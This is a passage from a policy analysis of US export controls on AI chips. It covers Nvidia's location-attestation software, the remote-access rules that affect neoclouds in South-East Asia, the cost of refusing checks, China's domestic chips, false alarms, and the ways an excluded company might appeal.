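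Huawei's Ascend chips use a software framework called CANN instead of CUDA. The Chinese company DeepSeek has shown that a leading developer can switch, by optimising its V4 model for Ascend. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before the launch, and a university in Malaysia would be unlikely to get the same help.

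Huawei compensates for slower chips by linking more of them. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* says the CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 chips, can rival a 72-chip Nvidia system on some measures but costs $8 million and is out of reach for smaller developers.

A foreign buyer may not be able to get Huawei's Ascend chips at all. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward its next training chip by nine months while admitting that it could not meet demand. Even DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest chips. There is also a legal risk. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could breach US export controls, because it presumed that their makers had used US technology without permission.

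### Renting elsewhere or needing less

A tenant can avoid both US measures by renting in the United States, but only if capacity is available. Earlier in 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

The remote-access rule has since made it easier to find chips in Asia, at least for tenants with no Chinese owner. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* quotes the head of Liquid Compute, a start-up that tracks rental prices, as saying that neoclouds that had counted on Chinese customers now have excess capacity. The company's index of B300 rental prices fell 7% in less than a month, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. A Berlin start-up may therefore get a better deal in Malaysia than a month earlier, as long as it answers questions about its owners.

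A tenant refused by one provider could also divide its work among several. Ansari notes that each provider sees only its own part, which makes a large user harder to recognise. Dividing a single training run is inefficient, though, because the chips must constantly exchange results, and links between distant sites are much slower than those inside a data centre. Dividing the work is more practical when it consists of many small experiments or serving a finished model to customers.

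More efficient models reduce the number of chips a user needs. DeepSeek's V4 has up to a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only about 37 billion of them for each step, so it needs roughly 4% of the arithmetic it would if it used them all. But the whole model still has to fit in memory. At one byte per parameter, that would take 13 H100s, so a user with one eight-chip server couldn't run it. Efficiency also helps rivals that accepted the check, and many of them will use the savings to train larger models.

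### Asking for an exemption

An operator that objects to one kind of check may not need a full exemption. The June text allows audits and certified inventories as well as timed signals, so an operator that dislikes monitoring software could offer to be audited instead. Nvidia has not said whether it would accept an audit in place of Fleet Intelligence.

An operator with large restricted tenants has to ask BIS for a licence, and the delay can be expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* cites a cloud executive who complained that nobody knew how to apply as the 90-day deadline approached. Bankers have halted about $500 million of credit to Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that planned to serve TikTok's owner, ByteDance. If a dispute delayed 1,000 B300s by 90 days, and tenants would have used them 80% of the time at $7.19 an hour each, the operator would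 lose $12.4 million in rent.

### Five users

The same refusal can be almost free for one user and ruinous for another.

| User | What it can refuse | For how long | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US cloud company | Outside auditors and timed signals, if BIS accepts its own inventory | Indefinitely | Keeping a reliable inventory |
| Neocloud outside the United States | Monitoring of the chips it has | Months, if its tenants want the newest chips | No new chips |
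| University laboratory | Monitoring of an existing cluster | Years | Slower research as the cluster ages |
| Start-up that only rents | One provider's questions | Until the other providers it can afford ask them too | A move and possibly a higher rent |
| Government building national capacity | Any inspection on its own territory | As long as it can do without new US chips | Much less computing power |

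A large US cloud company has the most freedom, because the June text exempts its chips at home and lets it certify its own inventory abroad. Its customers are the greater risk. Tencent, for example, has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia from Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Oracle has to find out who its tenant is, and it could lose the business if BIS denied a licence.

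The neocloud is least able to refuse, because it needs new Nvidia chips to keep its tenants. Nvidia reportedly more than halved its list of authorised buyers in Asia during 2026. A neocloud under suspicion can also lose its data centre. The landlord of Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia ended Megaspeed's contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to someone else, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

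A university that owns its cluster is much better placed to refuse. Suppose a laboratory abroad has 64 H100s and uses them 60% of the time. Renting the same hours from Nebius would cost $1.5 million a year, so keeping the cluster is worthwhile even if Nvidia never sells the laboratory another chip. When the laboratory replaces the cluster, it will have to accept some check or rent in the United States.

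A start-up that rents 64 H100s around the clock would pay $2.3 million a year at the median price on a specialised cloud and $4.4 million on one of the largest clouds. If its current provider requires it to name its investors, it may find another at a similar price that doesn't. But if only the expensive providers will accept it, refusing costs an extra $2.1 million a year, and those providers are likely to require this too.

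Although a government can refuse entry to its data centres, and no US agency can force its way in, it can't make a supplier deliver chips. A government without a domestic chip industry would have to choose between accepting some form of inspection and buying from China, which doesn't make enough chips to meet its own needs.

### When refusal pays

Refusing makes financial sense only if complying would cost more than everything refusal is likely to cost:

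*C* > *F* + *p* × *M* + *q* × *S*

*C* is the cost of compliance and *F* is the feature loss. *M* is the loss if customers leave, and *p* is the chance that they do. *S* is the loss if the supplier withholds chips, and *q* is the chance of that.

Suppose a neocloud in Asia has 1,000 B300s and plans to buy 1,000 more. The table shows what refusing would cost it over one year, using Liquid Compute's index rents of $7.19 an hour for November 2026 and $4.55 for a year earlier. The assumptions are illustrative because nobody has published how often refusal leads to either kind of exclusion.

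| Item | Assumption | At $7.19 | At $4.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from existing chips | Tenants use them 80% of the time | $50.4 million | $31.9 million |
| Compliance, *C* | $200,000 for staff and audits, plus 1% of rent from tenants who leave | $0.7 million | $0.5 million |
| Feature loss, *F* | $100,000 for another monitoring tool | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Market exclusion, *p* × *M* | 20% chance that 30% of the chips stand empty for six months | $1.5 million | $1.0 million |
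| Supply exclusion, *q* × *S* | 50% chance of losing a year's profit on the new chips | $10.2 million | $0.9 million |
| Total cost of refusal | | $11.8 million | $2.0 million |

Complying is cheap because Fleet Intelligence is free to use, as Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) notes. Tom's Hardware puts the price of a B300 "rack" outside China at about $600,000, which fits an eight-chip server. On that basis, each chip costs $75,000, or $15,000 a year over five years. With another $15,000 per chip each year for power, buildings, staff and interest, 1,000 new chips would cost $30 million a year and earn a yearly profit of $20.4 million at the higher rent.

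At that rent, supply exclusion makes up 86% of the cost of refusal. At the lower rent, the new chips would barely make a profit, so losing them would matter about as much as losing tenants. The supplier's leverage over a neocloud therefore depends on high rents and would weaken if a glut of chips brought rents down.

The neocloud should comply in both cases, but refusing may be better if its tenants want secrecy. Suppose a tenant that rents a tenth of the chips would leave if the neocloud installed the software, and those chips then stood empty all year. At $7.19 an hour, compliance would cost $5.2 million. A neocloud with no plans to grow should then refuse, because refusal would cost only $1.6 million without supply exclusion. One that wanted the 1,000 new chips should refuse only if the chance of losing them was below about 18%.

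The same rule applies to demands about customers. Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that sellers have told neoclouds to exclude Chinese firms, even those renting only part of the capacity, if they want to keep buying chips. Suppose a Chinese-owned company rents 200 of the 1,000 B300s, which is below the limit in the remote-access rule. Dropping it would cost $10.1 million if the chips stood empty for a year, but only $2.5 million if the neocloud found new tenants after three months. Keeping it would risk the $20.4 million profit on new chips. The neocloud should keep the tenant only if the chance of being cut off is below about 49% in the first case or 12% in the second. After such an explicit warning, the chance is probably higher.

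### China's own chips

China's government is pushing companies to do without US chips on a scale no single operator could attempt. Nvidia's share of AI accelerators shipped in China fell from 55% in 2025 to 34% in the first half of 2026. Baptista and Pan report the research firm IDC's counts for that half in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*: 678,000 Nvidia chips, down 44% from a year earlier, and 572,000 Huawei chips, up from just over 300,000.

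Jensen Huang has put Nvidia's share in China at zero. His figure and IDC's may differ because they count different things. IDC didn't say which Nvidia products it included, and Eastland reports that Nvidia still sells less powerful chips in China, worth $2.4 billion in the three months to October. In a share measured in units, a cheap card counts as much as a top accelerator, so neither figure shows how much of China's computing power comes from Nvidia.

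Beijing partly caused the fall. Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* reports that by November 2025 officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign ones. Two months later they told technology companies to pause purchases of the H200, an older Nvidia chip that Washington had just agreed to let them buy. The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* adds that officials were considering a quota that would require H200 buyers to buy Chinese chips too.

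By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without import approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nvidia had shipped only slightly more chips than that to China in the first half of the year. Beijing had let in only small batches, reportedly for training, and wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese hardware. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang privately warned large users that anyone who refused domestic chips was a traitor, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), a Taiwanese article that draws on the Wall Street Journal.

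This policy has left Chinese companies short of chips. Tom's Hardware puts the supply of Chinese-designed chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, including about a million made overseas, and demand at well over 5 million. Chinese chips are also weaker. UDN reports that Nvidia's best chip has about four times the computing power of Huawei's best, and that the research firm Bernstein put China's AI computing power in 2025 at 14% of the US total.

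Chips rented abroad had filled part of the gap, supplying about 30% of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies. Replacing all of that power domestically would take 43% more domestic capacity, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is already running at 98% of capacity. The start-up Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next model, and its rival Moonshot has warned that major releases could take more than a year instead of six months, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*.

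### Whether restrictions strengthen Huawei

Huang's main argument against tighter controls is that they help Huawei grow by protecting its home market. There is good evidence that Huawei is benefiting. It expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and DeepSeek's decision to optimise V4 for Ascend will make it easier for others to do the same. Tencent is considering spending up to half of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips and rentals on Chinese suppliers instead. Four people familiar with the companies' plans link this shift to the November rule.

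But Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips badly enough to pay several times the normal price. A B300 system that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. A Reuters review, summarised in Financial Express' *Over $3 billion in China AI projects linked to restricted Nvidia processors*, found Chinese projects worth $3.2 billion that specified restricted Nvidia chips. That sum includes buildings and power systems, and some of the chips may never have arrived.

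The premium is much smaller for older chips. One provider in eastern China asked 14.58 yuan (about $2.20) an hour for an H100 on a five-year contract, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. That is close to the $2.35 that one-year contracts cost in SemiAnalysis's rental index in March. Demand seems strongest for chips that Huawei can't yet match.

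In the short run, restrictions give Huawei more orders than it can fill. The price of its 950PR chip has risen about 20%, and a Chinese company that loses access to Nvidia can't simply buy the same computing power at home. The long run is harder to judge, because the extra revenue could pay for new factories. SMIC is trying to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, expects the shortage of manufacturing capacity to ease substantially after about five years, while analysts cited by UDN think China will need at least a decade to build the most advanced chipmaking machines.

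Huang's argument is therefore plausible for an outright ban, especially over five years or more, though Beijing's import limits also protect Huawei. It is weaker for location checks, because a foreign buyer that accepts the check can keep buying from Nvidia. A neocloud in Johor that turned to Huawei to avoid a daily attestation would have to rewrite software, risk breaching US export controls, and compete for chips with Chinese companies that already wait more than a year for them.

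## Who decides on exclusion, and what protects a user excluded by mistake

A neocloud that accepts Nvidia's check keeps its access to new chips only while it passes, so it depends on whoever sets the test and judges the result, which with Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia. Nvidia also decides whether to sell the neocloud more chips, but BIS can forbid the sale.

### Who holds each power

| Power | Who holds it for Nvidia's chips | What the holder can learn | What the holder can cut off |
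|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying and revoking chips' signing keys | Nvidia | Little | A chip's ability to pass any later check |
| Setting reference values | Nvidia | Little | A pass for chips with unapproved firmware |
| Running the verifier | Nvidia, in Fleet Intelligence | Which chips answered, and with what firmware | A valid result |
| Keeping a chip registry | No single body yet, though sellers have sales records | Who bought which chips and where they should be | Nothing directly |
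| Granting export licences | BIS | What applicants disclose about buyers and tenants | Lawful shipments |
| Deciding on sales | Nvidia, server makers and distributors | What buyers disclose | New chips, parts and support |
| Managing tenants' accounts | Operators | Names, payments and usage | Rented computing power |
| Issuing operating licences | Nobody yet | Whatever a renewal requires | Nearly all of a chip's speed |

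If Nvidia revoked a certificate by mistake, the neocloud would have to ask Nvidia to correct it, and Nvidia would also decide whether to deliver the neocloud's next order. The Chip Security Act would add a government record of exported chips, so BIS would depend less on what sellers choose to tell it.

The government of the country where the chips are may hold none of these powers. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*).

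### Control of a hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a government can gain power from a privately run network. Many such networks send most of their traffic through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can demand to see what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the *panopticon effect*, after a prison designed so that one guard could watch every inmate. The government can also order the hub to cut someone off, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

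Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under US and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which then struggled to receive payment for oil.

Nvidia is a similar hub for AI chips. Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and institutions that can use it. The United States has both, since Nvidia is based in California and BIS can restrict shipments of its chips even when TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

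Until recently, the US government could block a shipment of chips far more easily than it could see where they went afterwards. Attestation and location checks mainly add surveillance, and customer checks extend it to tenants. This surveillance makes exclusion easier because a supplier has to identify a customer before it can cut that customer off. An operating licence would combine surveillance and exclusion in one procedure, since the authority could demand information at each renewal and slow the chip down by refusing to renew.

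An operator that Nvidia stops supplying keeps the chips it has, so it is in a better position than a bank cut off from SWIFT, which loses its connection at once. But Nvidia can also impose its own conditions. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has warned neoclouds to limit Chinese clients to 49%, presumably of their capacity. That limit would keep them just below the level at which BIS's older control applies, but a neocloud that exceeded it could lose its supply before BIS had decided anything.

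A hub loses power when users find a way around it, as China is trying to do by making its own chips. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing is becoming less concentrated, and that the more secure hardware checks could take about as long to develop as the concentration lasts. This gives the United States a reason to use its position soon, and other governments a reason to become less dependent on it.

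### When half the alarms are false

Even a very accurate check can produce as many false alarms as true ones if few chips are in the wrong place. Take an invented example with 100,000 chips, 100 of which smugglers have diverted. The check catches 95% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.001 × 99,900 ≈ 100

Just under half of the 195 alarms are true. The share depends heavily on how common diversion is. With 1,000 diverted chips, 91% of alarms would be true, but with only 10, 9% would be. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting AI training from power consumption, and thinks regulators need them before basing decisions on such readings.

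If false alarms have random causes, repeating the check on the 195 flagged chips would leave about 90 true alarms and probably no false ones. But a chip with a poor network connection will probably fail the same check again, so the second test should use a different method, such as an inspection.

Large operators will also have more false alarms than small ones, simply because they have more chips. An honest operator with 5,000 chips should expect five each time the verifier runs the check. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

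1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99%

A supplier that stopped deliveries after a single alarm would cut off almost every large operator. It would do better to act only when a fleet produces unusually many alarms for its size.

The consequence of an alarm matters as much as its error rate. If a false alarm starts an inquiry, the honest operator has to explain a slow reply or let someone count its machines. If the alarm stops supply, the operator also loses the income from its next chips. At the rents and usage assumed earlier for a neocloud in Asia, a 90-day delay to 1,000 B300s costs $12.4 million.

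Letting deliveries continue during an inquiry is also risky, because a diverter could receive another 1,000 chips, worth about $75 million, before an inspector arrives. A short hold is a reasonable compromise. Holding the order for 14 days would cost an honest operator about $1.9 million in rent, while a diverter would receive no more chips. But the hold needs a firm deadline, because a supplier with too few inspectors could otherwise extend it from two weeks to three months.

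Nvidia stopped shipping servers to South-East Asia before anyone had raised an alarm about a particular buyer. According to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, it was unclear whether the halt was temporary, because Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply with the new US rules.

Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) reports that the halt could delay Firmus Grid, an Nvidia-backed neocloud with two Malaysian projects intended for OpenAI and an agreement to rent computing power to Meta. A person familiar with the matter told the outlet that there is a way to release the held shipments, but gave no timetable.

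### Challenging a government decision

A company's options depend on whether BIS has refused a licence, put the company on the Entity List or done neither.

**Licence refusals** have the clearest procedure. Under the Export Administration Regulations, BIS normally has to tell an applicant that it intends to refuse and allow 20 days for a response. If BIS then refuses, the applicant has 45 days to appeal to the head of BIS. This can correct a factual mistake, such as a wrong parent company, but the same agency decides the appeal. The applicant is also often the exporter, and a chip supplier may not want to spend months arguing for one neocloud.

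A listed company can ask the End-User Review Committee to remove it. The committee includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. It can add a company by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one, so a single department can block a removal. The standard for listing is also low, since a significant risk of future involvement in harmful activity can be enough. BIS's ordinary appeal procedure doesn't cover the committee's decisions.

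A company may also be restricted without appearing on the list. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If the suspension were not extended, a company at least half owned by a listed one would first have to sort out its ownership.

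Courts offer limited help. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge arbitrary decisions by US agencies. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi used that law in 2021 to get a judge to suspend its place on a Defense Department blacklist, but a company on BIS's list generally can't do the same. It can still argue that BIS exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution, though foreign companies without a presence or property in the United States often struggle to claim constitutional rights.

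The doubt about BIS's authority over rented computing may soon disappear as well. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act has provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in foreign data centres. If Congress passes them, an operator would find it harder to argue that BIS had regulated remote access without authority. Nvidia said on 30 November that it supports legislation to authorise the new rule.

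A neocloud that loses supply because it triggered a red flag has no BIS decision to appeal. It can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review. For example, it could ask BIS to specify what evidence clears a red flag. An answer would help the next operator in its position but wouldn't release its own servers.

### Challenging a supplier

Contract law helps most with orders that a supplier has already accepted. A neocloud that has paid a deposit for 500 servers might recover it, and perhaps some of its losses, if the seller cancels without a good reason. But supply contracts commonly excuse a seller from delivering when doing so would risk breaking export rules, and many limit damages. An ordinary contract claim also can't force a supplier to accept the neocloud's next order.

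The buyer may also have no contract with the company that made the decision. In the South-East Asian halt, customers had ordered from server makers such as Dell, which could cite Nvidia's instruction. Buyers in some countries might also have a claim under competition law because Nvidia dominates the market, but Nvidia would have a strong defence if it could show that it was trying to comply with export controls.

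That leaves an appeal to Nvidia itself, but the company has published no procedure for one. It is recruiting a chief compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board. This officer could review disputed exclusions if someone else had made the original decision, but Nvidia's announcement doesn't mention such reviews. Nvidia would have a commercial reason to reconsider a mistake that excluded a large customer, but much less reason to do so for a small neocloud.

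### What a tenant lacks

A tenant usually has even fewer remedies, because it has no contract with Nvidia and hasn't applied to BIS for anything. It may not know that a check failed. Its operator may close the account because the tenant didn't say who owns it, because of another customer's nationality, or because of a chip the tenant never used. The cloud contract may let the operator suspend service on suspicion, a term Katten advises operators to include. The most useful protection would then be time to download data and finish a training run.

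Exclusion can also spread beyond the original decision. When BIS put Megaspeed and its associates on the Entity List, it formally restricted supplies under US export controls. Malaysia went further and told its companies not to do business with the listed firms, according to *Malaysian Firms Told To Avoid US-Blacklisted Companies Over NVIDIA Chip Issue*. Its trade ministry said it would also advise data centres against hosting them, leasing them space or serving them. Malaysia wanted to protect local companies from trouble with Washington. But if BIS had listed one of the firms by mistake, removal from the list would not automatically bring back its landlord or customers.

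### Alleged backdoors and dependence on the United States

The dispute over whether Nvidia's chips contain hidden controls became public on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia had recently said it would resume selling the H20 in China. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and claimed that technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

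Nvidia denied the allegation. It said in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

Later events support part of China's concern but not the allegation itself. Within 16 months, Nvidia required some foreign customers to use software that reports location. Operators install that software knowingly, which is very different from a hidden circuit that could disable a chip. But a buyer can't easily prove that no such circuit exists, because inspecting a finished chip in enough detail remains a research problem. Beijing also has an interest in the accusation, since distrust of Nvidia helps Chinese chipmakers.

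Other governments can worry about dependence even if they don't believe the chips contain backdoors. Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that on 18 November, the day before the remote-access rule took effect, the country's trade minister was still asking Washington to clarify the restrictions and planned to notify the projects once he had official word. A rule made in Washington can thus change the prospects of a foreign industry before the industry's own government has had time to explain the rule.

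Nvidia also depends on Southeast Asia, which gives governments there some influence. According to CNA, the company booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though this included some sales to Taiwan and China. Malaysia or Singapore can argue that excessive restrictions would reduce Nvidia's sales, but neither can overrule the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

Supporters of verification reply that it would let more countries buy chips. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that without verification, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which drives buyers towards Chinese alternatives, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. Location checks would let BIS approve sales to honest buyers. Baker and colleagues suggest that effective verification of how buyers use chips could also replace bans on whole countries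 and increase US companies' revenue.

BIS's January 2026 rule is a partial precedent. It allowed some chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the recipient screened its remote users. Under the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau also could not exceed half the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The rule shows that BIS will sometimes pair extra checks with extra access. It is weaker evidence that such access will last, because Beijing blocked most imports and Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200.

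The November rule requires licences for most buyers in five countries, including those whose chips have passed every check. BIS may count a good record in an operator's favour, but the rule, as law firms describe it, doesn't promise approval. A licence exception after, say, a year of successful checks would give operators a definite benefit in return for the information they hand over.

### Safeguards

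Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate limits could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. The table shows which of the main safeguards already exist.

| Safeguard | In Nvidia's checks | In BIS's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only telemetry | Yes | Not applicable |
| Open-source agent | Yes | Not applicable |
| Independent verifier | No | Laboratory tests for some exports to China |
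| Limits on data use | Partial | Confidentiality rules, with exceptions |
| Notice and appeal | No published procedure | Yes for licences, weaker for listings |
| Expiry dates | None published | Yes for temporary denial orders, not for listings |

Because its telemetry is read-only, Fleet Intelligence cannot change settings or shut down a server, but a supplier could still read the data and cancel an order. A later version could also be able to do more. Because the source code is published, an operator can inspect each update before installing it, and compile the program itself to be sure that it runs the code it inspected. Neither read-only telemetry nor published source code helps if Nvidia's attestation service returns a wrong result.

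*An independent verifier* could recheck a disputed report, because the chip's signature is valid no matter who checks it, and this would expose a fault in Nvidia's service. It would not settle whether Nvidia should have revoked a certificate or rejected an old firmware version, unless the verifier could also review those decisions. Independence would also help people who want strict enforcement, since Nvidia profits from being lenient with its largest customers.

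BIS's January rule offers a limited model for independent review. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that a laboratory with no financial stake in the parties must test the chips before export. But the laboratory checks whether the chips match the licence application, not whether a customer has behaved properly. It must also be headquartered in the United States, so a foreign government might reasonably doubt its neutrality. A panel with members from the buyer's country would be more credible abroad.

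Limits on data use would keep a location check from becoming general surveillance. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings when usage reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without inspecting the customer's data or code. A similar rule could let BIS learn that a chip is in Malaysia without receiving its power readings. Before the November requirement, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia has not said whether that will remain true for neoclouds that must use it.

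US law protects much of what companies tell BIS from public disclosure, but it doesn't stop the government from using the information. Demands for information are also growing. Policy Risk reports that exporters using the January rule must give BIS lists of intended remote users in China and several other countries. The best way to keep an agency from later finding new uses for chip readings would be to collect fewer of them.

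Notice and appeal would protect an honest operator most, because an appeal can correct an error, while the other safeguards mainly make errors less likely. The notice should name the chip and the test it failed, and someone who did not raise the alarm should hear the operator's reply. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, because an operator could otherwise move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The supplier can still give the operator two weeks to answer the findings of an unannounced inspection.

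Expiry dates protect operators from exclusions that continue only because nobody reviews them. BIS already uses them in temporary denial orders, which stop a company's exports and normally lapse after 180 days unless the agency renews them. A supplier's hold on an order could likewise lapse after 14 days unless an inspector had found evidence of diversion. The operator would not have to prove its innocence to get the order released. A supplier such as Nvidia could still decline the order, so an expiry date works best alongside a contract that obliges the supplier to deliver once the hold ends.
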